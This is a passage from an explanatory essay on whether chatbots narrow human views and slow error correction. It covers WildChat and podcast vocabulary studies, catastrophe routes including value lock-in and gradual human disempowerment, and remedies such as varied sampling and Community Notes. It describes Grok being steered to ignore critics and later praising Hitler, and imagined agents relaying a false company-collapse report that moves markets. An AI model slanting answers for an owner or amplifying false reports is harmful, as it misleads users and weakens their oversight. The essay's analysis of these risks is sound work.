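Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They arranged the concepts from these conversations in a tree from general to specific, then measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were in the tree. Their main tests covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

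If the loop narrows people's thinking, this variety should fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Variety should also start to fall faster when a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one. The main measure showed this faster fall at all three version changes with enough data, although other measures gave different results for one of them. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

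This is thin evidence for a loop. A new version may be better at some tasks and so attract different requests, which would change the messages without any change in what people believe. The updates were also at most months apart, which leaves little time for people to absorb a model's views and publish them, and for the next version to be trained on them. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments on their own users.

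### AI words in human speech

Vocabulary is easier to trace than belief, because early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more often than people did. "Delve" soon became more common in scientific abstracts and peer reviews. That alone doesn't show that people had started using the word themselves, since they may have pasted in ChatGPT's text. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) therefore studies unscripted podcasts, where speakers have to find their own words.

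Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, did this on a much larger scale, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, keeping only conversations that a classifier judged to be spontaneous. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had previously followed the same trend. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent above this estimate. The increase was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts.

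Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13. Words it avoided did not become rarer.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. People copy each other's words to a similar degree, but a chatbot can talk to hundreds of millions of people, far more than any human speaker does.

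Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer be an independent anchor for training. If so, the protection that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in human text weakens over time, because even text people write unaided carries traces of earlier models. Yakura and colleagues' evidence supports this for vocabulary, but a change in vocabulary matters little by itself. A café worker who has started to say "meticulous" can still report that her shifts were cut, and a model can still learn it from her.

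More encouragingly, the use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT, by 15 per cent in science and technology podcasts and by 35 per cent in a general sample. People had learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and later OpenAI models used it much less. Both the public and the company therefore reacted against the loop once they had noticed it. But the use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, remained elevated, and an argument that is missing from everyone's answers gives people nothing to react to.

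### Why newer models are not narrower

Wright and colleagues found that the variety of claims in AI answers mostly rose between late 2022 and August 2025, although a strong feedback loop should make each generation of models less varied than the last. AI-written text was spreading across the web in those years, so if the loop was narrowing the models' answers, other changes more than offset it. Developers can choose and filter their data, keep old human text and change how they tune a model. The experiments on model collapse deliberately leave out most of these measures.

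The loop may also have had too little time to work. A model released in 2025 was trained mostly on text that people wrote before chatbots were common. Beliefs probably return to training data more slowly than pasted text, since somebody has to adopt them and then write something. Rising variety is therefore strong evidence against models already collapsing, but much weaker evidence against a slow drift in the assumptions that people and models share.

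A more varied model can also keep repeating the same errors and omissions. To detect that kind of drift, researchers would have to track specific errors and omissions from models to people and back. The podcast study tracked words instead, and the WildChat study tracked topics.

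## How uncorrected errors could become a catastrophe

Researchers use the term existential catastrophe for human extinction, or for a decline from which humanity could never recover. A narrower debate could contribute to one only if people were wrong about something that can do enormous harm, and stayed wrong until it was too late to repair the damage. Most shared errors are less serious. For example, a country could be wrong about the minimum wage for thirty years and end up somewhat poorer than it needed to be, which would be a real harm but not a catastrophe.

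Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give a rough formula that helps to show where shared errors would matter:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope

The formula is notional, and the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. In an epidemic, the virus is the hazard. A shared error about how it spreads makes people more vulnerable, even though the virus is no deadlier, because they take the wrong precautions. It also makes them less able to cope, because they are slow to realise that the precautions aren't working.

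There are at least four ways this could lead to catastrophe, and each needs something more than similar answers:

| Route | What else must be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A missed danger | Advisers overlook the same grave danger, and nobody else corrects them in time | Different models and experts point out different dangers |
| A permanent moral error | A society builds its values into AI systems and can no longer change them | Models' values keep changing as people's values do |
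| An unnoticed loss of control | AI systems take over people's roles, and people don't notice or can't resist | People limit AI's role even when this is costly |
| Steered beliefs | An owner or government can slant the systems most people use | Users discover the slant and switch |

Most writing on these dangers starts from a problem other than AI giving people similar and mostly accurate answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "eroded epistemics" to mean that humanity becomes less rational because of a flood of misinformation or highly persuasive AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) expects personalised content to fragment people's shared picture of reality, and argues that the harm to collective judgement could lead to "perhaps catastrophic risk". Both give reasons to think that poor collective judgement is dangerous, but neither shows that similar and mostly accurate answers would cause it.

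### A danger that every adviser misses

Suppose a government asks five advisers whether a new technology could cause a disaster, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing the danger. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. Now suppose half of each adviser's chance of error comes from a blind spot they all share. All five will then miss the danger about one time in ten, although each adviser is as reliable as before.

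The 2008 financial crisis was partly a failure of this kind. Banks, investors and regulators relied on a few rating agencies, whose models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the United States at once. *The Signal and the Noise* (Nate Silver, 2012) reports that Standard & Poor's gave one type of complex security its top rating and estimated a 0.12 per cent chance of default within five years, but about 28 per cent of these securities defaulted. Some investors saw the problem and bet against the market, but their dissent did not correct the error in time.

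Language models often choose the same wrong answers in tests, so officials who consult several of them could get much the same opinion from each. But those tests provide little evidence about whether models overlook the same grave dangers. Researchers could study this by training models only on text from before a past disaster, asking them what might go wrong, and comparing their answers with the warnings that human experts gave at the time.

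Governments also have inspectors, intelligence services and scientists who take their own measurements. A shared blind spot in AI models would lead to disaster only if these people relied on the models too, or if officials ignored their findings.

### A moral error that becomes permanent

Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Most psychiatrists, the law and public opinion supported that view, so an AI system that favoured any of them would have repeated it. In 1957, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker showed experts the results of personality tests taken by 30 gay and 30 straight men, and the experts could not tell the two groups apart. It took another 16 years, and protests by gay activists, for the association to change its position.

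The error lasted so long partly because nothing forced psychiatrists to notice it. The people it harmed had to convince everyone else, which was possible because psychiatrists, voters and legislators could still change their minds.

Value lock-in would remove that possibility. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe two forms it could take. Technology could perpetuate the values of a powerful group, or a society could get stuck in a bad arrangement despite every attempt to change it. They point out that the rising cost of computing power and data could leave the most powerful AI systems in fewer and fewer hands. A government with such systems could use them to censor and monitor its citizens. If citizens also depended on its AI, they would find the government harder to overthrow.

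Human institutions tend to drift from their founders' values, because members die and are replaced by people with different values. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that highly advanced AI could prevent this. People can copy software exactly and check each copy against the original, so an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years. Their argument concerns what is technically possible, and doesn't show that anyone would build such an institution or that it would survive its rivals.

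Today's models are far from this. Developers replace them every few months, and the models' answers to moral questions change as a result. Simulations of lock-in, such as those by Qiu and colleagues, also leave out most of the ways people change their minds. Some resistance to change is good. Constitutions make it hard to abolish free elections, and few people would want an AI system that dropped its objection to torture whenever the public mood changed. The danger is greatest if people give AI systems lasting authority over institutions before finding their own worst moral errors.

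### A loss of control that people do not notice

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system planning to take over. People influence governments and companies partly through votes and purchases, and partly because these institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot. If AI systems do the work, generate the tax revenue and staff the security forces, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests.

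Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so can more easily ignore them. They apply similar reasoning to culture. Historically, an ideology that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can also create and spread ideas, a harmful ideology might need far fewer human believers to survive.

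Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the economy and public opinion can corrupt each other as well as keep each other in check, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to influence both governments and smokers. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they become dependent on a government that no longer depends on them.

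People could easily misread the early signs. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first stage of automation, then collapse before machines can do every job. A worker who judged AI by her pay would have good reason to welcome it until shortly before her wages collapsed. If every chatbot she consulted described the trend in the same hopeful terms, she might never hear a reason for doubt.

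People may also lose skills they need to supervise AI. In a Polish study of colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before they began using AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the doctors detected 6 per cent fewer tumours after several months of using AI, but the fall was 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the change.

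The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers fear a similar loss of judgement among the people who oversee AI in critical sectors. Marchal and colleagues describe a version of this concern in which AI agents produce information faster than anyone can verify it, and people come to depend on AI as the only expert in fields they no longer understand.

Gradual disempowerment could happen without shared errors, though they would make it harder to stop. People might see exactly what was happening and still fail to prevent it, because any company or country that gave up AI would fall behind those that didn't. A well-informed public would also need to be able to act together.

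### An owner or government that steers the answers

Whoever controls a widely used AI system can change the answers millions of people receive without having to persuade editors or teachers. The best-documented examples involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found that its standing instructions included a line to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May, Grok began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change.

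In July, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. Within days, Grok was posting praise of Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction and apologised. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, which suggests that even a determined owner can't steer a model precisely.

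People noticed these changes quickly because the answers were bizarre and many appeared publicly on X, Musk's social network. It would be much harder to notice a model leaving out one inconvenient argument in private chats. xAI now publishes Grok's standing instructions, but these don't show how the company trained the model.

Unlike a company, which can steer only its own products, a government can influence every product in its market. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers should not build into their models. Under guidance issued that December, agencies must write these principles into their contracts and ask suppliers for documents such as descriptions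 of each model.

The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public, and a government may reasonably want neutral software. But here the buyer, a government with strong political views, decides what counts as neutral. Companies that don't want to maintain a separate version for officials have an incentive to adjust the model everyone uses.

China's rules go much further. Since August 2023, generative AI services open to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must keep a list of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those tested. A second list contains questions the model should answer. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these, so developers can't comply by making it refuse everything.

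It is less clear how far steering would change beliefs. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI cites an experiment in which a model optimised for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. That is a very large effect, but it was measured in a controlled setting, without a rival campaign or a sceptical friend to answer the model. Related research also found that more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, which gives opponents errors to expose.

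Successful steering would be a catastrophe only if it hid some grave danger or helped the people responsible stay in power indefinitely, as in value lock-in, so that voters could not later remove them.

### How smaller harms could combine

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without any single disastrous error. On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it collapses after an event it could once have survived. In her example, set in 2040, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and mass unemployment have made one another worse. People can no longer tell real documents and messages from fake ones, so they struggle to agree on what is happening.

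On this account, slower error correction could matter a great deal because a society has to recover from each shock before the next one. Suppose it starts with 100 points of resilience and loses 10 in each shock. If it regains all 10 before the next shock, it can continue indefinitely. If slower correction means it regains only 8, it will have lost half its resilience after 25 shocks, even though the shocks were all the same size.

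In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that society in their scenarios slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real people organise, protest and change direction. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and for citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account governments respond to this resistance by increasing surveillance.

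Jedlička's main point is still a good one. People have often resisted or redirected new technologies, and a forecast that only extends current trends will miss this. But opposition depends on some people seeing a problem and convincing others that it is serious. If AI systems made that less likely, they would weaken the opposition that he expects to interrupt these scenarios.

### Broadcasting, rival models and open weights

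Earlier societies also relied on a few sources and survived. In 1969, the evening news on three television networks reached about half of American homes. Americans still changed their minds about segregation and the Vietnam War during those years, and television helped by showing them police attacking civil rights marchers.

But the networks were never the only source, because the country also had more than 1,700 daily newspapers, most of them local. Broadcasts were also public, so a critic could respond the next day to what everyone had heard, whereas nobody outside a private chat knows what the chatbot left out. On the other hand, a chatbot user can ask for the best argument against a report, which a viewer could not ask of a newsreader.

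The comparison is also more reassuring if it includes only countries where broadcasting stayed fairly free. Maja Adena and colleagues found in 2015 that radio's effect on support for the Nazis depended on who controlled it. Radio reduced their support while the Weimar government controlled its political content, but increased it within weeks after Hitler became chancellor and took over the stations.

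Rival AI models protect well against a single owner changing its own model's answers. When Grok's answers changed, other companies' models did not change with them, and anyone could compare their answers with Grok's. Rival models protect less well against a government that regulates all of them, and least well against a blind spot that comes from training text they have in common.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a further protection. The *Preliminary Report* warns that developers cannot recall such a model after releasing it, but this also means that neither an owner nor a government can secretly rewrite the copies that people already have. In early 2025, the search company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre.

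That worked because Perplexity knew which subjects to look for. Chinese companies supply many of the leading open models and have to follow China's content rules at home, so open models add less political variety than one might expect from their number. Independent researchers can still find omissions more easily in open models than in closed ones.

### Errors that reality corrects and errors that it doesn't

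Reality exposes some mistakes however many people share them. If every AI system recommends the same faulty code, websites crash and programmers find the fault. What matters is whether people discover an error before the damage becomes permanent:

| Shared error | How people would find out | Could they undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Software fails within hours | Usually |
| Wrong advice about an epidemic | Cases rise over weeks or months | Only partly |
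| Too low an estimate of a rare disaster | Perhaps only when it happens | Perhaps not |
| A moral error | Victims and dissenters persuade others, over decades or longer | Partly, if institutions can still change |
| Gradual loss of control to AI | Early signs may look favourable | Perhaps not |

Fairly quick feedback can still come too late. If infections double every three days, a ten-day delay in correcting bad advice means about ten times as many infections. An error that lasts ten years may do less harm if its effects grow slowly.

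Experience does little to correct mistaken beliefs about the likelihood of rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 per cent a year, but everyone believes it is 0.1 per cent. The chance of fifty years without a disaster is 61 per cent if the true figure is 1 per cent, and 95 per cent if the popular belief is right. People could therefore learn very little from fifty safe years about which figure was correct. They would have to rely on theory, near misses and argument, which is where a shared blind spot does most harm.

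A false belief can become true because people act on it. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a healthy bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI agent that mistakes a fictional story about a company's collapse for news and reports it. Other agents repeat the report, and automated trades could push down the company's share price. Anyone who checked the price would take the fall as confirmation of the report.

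### A long chain with an unmeasured end

The strongest reason to doubt that uncorrected errors would become a catastrophe is that several conditions must all hold. The argument that AI makes shared errors last longer must be right, and an error must then concern a grave danger, escape every other check and last until the harm is permanent. If the argument had a one in three chance of being right and each of the three later steps had a one in ten chance, the probability of the whole chain would be about one in 3,000.

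That calculation covers one error on one path, but a society makes many over a century. Weaker correction could also contribute to a catastrophe without being its main cause. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it makes other existential risks more likely, and gives war between great powers as an example. Suppose wars, pandemics, AI and other dangers together had a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe this century. If weaker correction raised that chance by a twentieth, it would add half a percentage point, or one in 200.

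The two results differ by a factor of about 15, and both rest on invented numbers. No study provides real ones. The *Preliminary Report* says that the path from individual use of AI to the erosion of a society's knowledge "remains poorly understood", because existing evidence consists of snapshots that don't show how effects build up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it "highly speculative" that losses of individual autonomy could accumulate until they cause wider social harm. It adds that researchers have no methods for detecting such combined effects and only limited access to records of how people use chatbots.

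## Ways to keep views varied and errors correctable

Some remedies take so few resources that they are worth adopting even if the worst outcomes are very unlikely, while others would take a great deal. They also differ in whether they add independent evidence and judgement or only make AI outputs look less alike.

Suppose everyone who asks a chatbot about a higher minimum wage reads that it will eliminate five jobs in every hundred, when the true figure is two. The chatbot's developer then adds random variation, so some users read three and others seven. The answers now look like a range of opinions, but their average is still five.

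The formula for correlated judges shows how misleading this can be. If the shared error has a variance of 1 and the developer adds random errors with a variance of 3, the correlation between answers falls from 1 to 0.25. The answers now seem to be worth four independent opinions instead of one. But the error variance of each answer has risen from 1 to 4, so the average is as inaccurate as before. Variety corrects an error only if some answers draw on something the others missed.

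### Asking for several answers at once

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, a user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes and the probability of each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that a tuned model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but that the most typical response to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a varied set resembling the range in the training text. Users can also ask for only answers with a probability below, say, 10 per cent.

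In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary requests did, although quality fell somewhat in smaller models. In one family of open models, ordinary requests for poems kept 24 per cent of the variety the model had before post-training, and verbalized sampling kept 67 per cent.

Asking for probabilities, as verbalized sampling does, may add little to asking for several answers. When people rated how much two jokes differed on a scale from 1 to 4, ordinary requests scored 1.83, verbalized sampling 3.01, and asking for five jokes without probabilities 2.93. The probabilities made more difference for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, and sometimes worse.

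Jokes are also an easy case. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments by having five leading models write essays on the questions from 195 New York Times debates, each of which had invited several writers to answer one question. Within a debate, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'.

The researchers then asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. The share of unique arguments rose to between 45 and 82 per cent, depending on the model, but each model still found only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. Together, the five models found 98 per cent of the arguments that several people had made, but 68 per cent of those that only one person had made. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, for example, only one model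 made a human writer's point that standards of hygiene differ between cultures.

That comparison slightly understates how well the models did. Newspaper editors choose contributors who will disagree, and a second group of human writers would also have missed some of the first group's arguments. About half of the arguments the models gave when prompted for variety matched none of the human ones, and some of those may have been good. Still, prompting for variety is least effective at producing the rare arguments that matter most for correcting a shared error.

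Variety can also lower accuracy when only one answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80 per cent. If it always gives its most probable answer, every user gets the right one. If it instead picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, one user in five gets a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy, but their main test of variety in factual answers used requests such as "Name a US state", which have many right answers. The probabilities can also mislead. For US states, they closely matched how often each state appeared in a large body of training text, but how often a disputed claim appears in such text is not a measure of how likely it is to be true.

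### Training models to give varied answers

Most people will never use a special prompt, so developers have tried to build variety into training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* describes DivPO, a method that favours answers that are both good and rare when selecting examples for preference tuning. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) combines the usual reward for quality with a reward for differing in meaning from the model's other answers. It reports that this improved both quality and novelty on five tests of writing and following instructions. In competition mathematics, the method improved both the accuracy of single attempts and the variety of solutions. Training for variety therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least where a developer can check the answers.

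A model trained this way will produce whatever the measure of variety rewards. Suppose it gives four answers about the minimum wage, two nearly identical ones about jobs and two nearly identical ones about prices. Four of the six pairs are far apart, so the average distance between answers is high even though there are only two ideas. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) warns of this problem and proposes using the determinant of a table of similarities between the answers. The determinant is zero if any two answers are identical and close to zero if any two are nearly identical.

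Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, measure how much of the range of valid answers a model covers, so a reworded answer does not count as a new one. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but in ten attempts the leading models tested gave only Euclid's. In the same study, stronger prompts recovered some of the missing variety but left a substantial gap. Changing a model's internal workings has also had modest effects so far. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports that two such methods made different models' answers 2.5 to 6.3 per cent less similar on two creative tasks.

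Kirsten and colleagues were able to check proofs against a list of valid ones. Nobody has a list of valid answers to questions about the minimum wage, so a developer who wants varied answers must decide which ones count as reasonable.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model could represent different views. They call the first Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. The three would lead to very different answers if Americans had asked in early 2021 whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15:

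| Kind of pluralism | What users would read | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overton: the range of reasonable answers | One reply with the cases for $15, for a smaller rise and for no rise | False balance |
| Steerable: the view a user requests | A case written from the standpoint of, say, a union or a small business | Stereotypes, and flattery on request |
| Distributional: answers in proportion to a population's views | "Yes" for about 62 per cent of users, in line with the polls, and "no" for most others | Repeating the population's mistakes |

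Only Overton pluralism shows every user an objection, which makes it the most useful for correcting errors. A model using it could have told the head teacher in April 2020 about the aerosol scientists. But Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population would agree with it, unless developers add further restrictions. By the second test, a popular myth about vaccines could appear beside the medical evidence. The researchers suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that models are poor at this.

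Steerable pluralism gives users more control by letting them choose the perspective a model answers from. A café owner who asks for an employer's view will probably read arguments he already knows, such as those about job losses, but he could learn something by asking for a waitress's view. If the model replies with a stereotype of a waitress, he may wrongly think he has heard the other side.

A model that matches a population's views is useful for simulating surveys but informs people poorly. Each user would get one opinion, more or less at random, and the public as a whole would get back the opinions it already had. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) also asks which population a model should match, since experts, local communities and users worldwide have different views, and points out that existing inequalities shape the distribution of opinions.

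A model can learn to give a range of answers directly, as in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, instead collected answers from models representing particular communities and had another model merge them. That brings in more sources, but the merging model may drop unusual views.

### Changing what AI systems read

Search systems can choose documents that differ from one another. In 1998, Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed scoring each candidate by its relevance, minus a penalty for resembling a document already chosen. With typical weights:

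score = 0.7 × relevance − 0.3 × similarity to the closest document already chosen

Suppose an AI search system has already chosen one study of job losses. It scores each remaining source by multiplying its relevance by 0.7 and subtracting 0.3 times its similarity to the chosen study. A second study of job losses has a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.9, so it scores 0.325. A report on cuts in working hours has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2, so it scores 0.36 and the system chooses it. Unlike random variation, choosing the report adds evidence, and it could correct the omission of working hours for everyone who asks. But an unreliable web page can also differ from the other sources, so the system still needs a good test of quality.

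AI systems could also search in local languages. Retrieval already makes answers more varied, but Wright and colleagues found that models' claims about several countries drew more on English-language articles than on local-language ones. A system answering a question about South Korea could search in Korean and translate what it finds. This would be slower, and in a country with a censored press it could replace a foreign account with the government's. It also needs testing, because readers may not notice more errors even when the sources are more varied.

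Labels on AI-written text mainly help developers, who can use them to keep the text out of training data. Google's SynthID, for example, adds a hidden statistical pattern that software can detect. Marchal and colleagues point out that such tools miss untagged text, and that AI authorship doesn't make text untrustworthy. They propose recording who created a piece of content and on whose authority, but acknowledge that governments or companies could use these records for surveillance. Labels also can't cover beliefs that people learn from a chatbot and then put into their own words.

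Paying human sources would help preserve the supply of new evidence if the money reached the people who produce it. In 2024, Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its posts, but the deal paid nothing to the people who wrote them. Paying publishers for each citation would be more direct, but most of the money would go to the outlets that AI systems already cite most. Public funding for local reporting or official statistics could pay for work that no AI system has yet cited.

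Using several specialised systems instead of one is promising in theory. Under some conditions, the local aggregators studied by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues did better than a single system, as did the separately trained models studied by Hodel and West. The benefit depends on the systems having different sources, so a medical chatbot and a legal one built on the same model may share most of their blind spots.

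### Thinking before asking

Users can protect their independence by forming a view before they see the AI system's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar methods with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The methods reduced people's acceptance of wrong AI advice more than explanations of the advice did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the methods that worked best, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

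Committing to a view can also make people stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

A written record of people's own answers may matter more to the group than which answers they finally adopt. Someone who writes down her answer before following a more accurate chatbot loses nothing by doing so, and others can still see where her judgement differed from the chatbot's. Committees could do this by collecting members' views before anyone consults an AI system, which would take a few minutes.

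Some older research supports asking for the strongest objection. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed people studies on whether the death penalty deters murder. Telling them to be fair did little to reduce their bias. Asking them how they would have judged the same study if it had reached the opposite result worked much better. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that someone playing devil's advocate stimulated original thinking less than a person who really disagreed. A chatbot asked for an objection is playing devil's advocate, and it may miss the rare objection that matters.

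Assistants can also make users do some of the reasoning. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an assistant could ask users what they think of an essay's structure before offering to write it. In the best trial of this approach, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot got 48 per cent better marks in practice than those without one, but did 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A tutoring version, which gave hints that teachers had helped to write, raised practice marks by 127 per cent and largely avoided the drop in exam marks.

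That trial shows that design can protect a skill, but not that people will become better at judging political claims, for which no teacher can supply an answer key. Students also have to practise, whereas someone who only wants a quick answer may switch to a chatbot that asks no questions.

### The Habermas Machine

AI systems can also help people hear one another. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects those likely to win the widest support. The members then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

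*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a 2023 British experiment in AI mediation, in which groups of about five people spent around twenty minutes on questions such as the minimum wage. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their opinions moved closer together. The best statements included dissenting points while respecting the majority's position.

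Flechtner (2026) objects in *The Deliberative Deficit* that people can like a statement without having learned from one another. The café owner and the waitress might both accept "raise wages gradually and support small businesses" without finding out that he cut her shifts. Flechtner argues that rankings of statements can't show whether members considered each other's reasons, but doesn't claim that the result is wrong.

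He proposes using an index that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. For each pair of people, it compares how similar their views on the relevant considerations are with how similarly they rank the policies. The group's score is:

1 − 2 × average gap between the two correlations

If two people's considerations correlate at 0.6 and their policy rankings at 0.5, the gap is 0.1 and the pair scores 0.8. People who disagree about policy can still score well if they disagree about the reasons to a similar degree.

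Flechtner used this index in 1,320 simulated discussions, each with five AI agents, on topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. The agents were about as respectful and well reasoned as people, but they started with roughly a third of the variety in views. Discussion raised their score by 0.029 at best, compared with 0.099 for people. In a small test, giving agents characters based on real participants made their views more varied than people's but did not improve the score, so the added variety did not lead to better joint reasoning.

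These results count strongly against replacing citizens with AI agents. They are weaker evidence against the Habermas Machine, because people supply its opinions and criticisms. A safer design would show members the original opinions beside the statement and let them talk before they vote. That would take longer, and organisers hope to use AI partly because small-group discussion is slow. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, suggests more modest uses, such as translating and summarising debates or comparing elected officials' actions with their promises, but says this potential is still largely unrealised.

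### Notes that opponents both find helpful

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users write corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The system estimates this by fitting a formula to all the ratings:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

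If only one side likes a note, the formula attributes the high ratings to shared viewpoints, so the note's helpfulness score stays low. In 2025, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that posts got 46 per cent fewer reposts after a note appeared than they otherwise would have. But notes often appear after most of a post's spread has happened, and X publishes fewer than one in ten of the notes users propose.

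This system corrects errors that one side makes and the other can see. It is much less useful when both sides share an error, because neither will rate the correction as helpful. It also relies on the two sides judging independently. X has let AI programs draft notes since 2025, but people still decide which to publish. If raters on both sides began asking the same chatbot whether a note was right, their ratings would reflect the chatbot's opinion but look like agreement between opponents.

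### Testing for even-handedness

Developers now test whether their models treat political sides equally. In November 2025, Anthropic published results from 1,350 pairs of prompts that made similar requests from opposing political positions. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave even-handed replies to 94 per cent of the pairs, compared with 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89 per cent for GPT-5. But only 28 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's replies acknowledged opposing arguments, so a model can treat both sides equally while seldom telling users about the other side's case. Some of the prompts, however, asked for persuasive essays, in which users may not want opposing arguments.

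Such tests can show that an owner has slanted a model, but not that a model gives both sides the same incomplete account. The results may also depend on how testers write the prompts, a problem that *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) examines.

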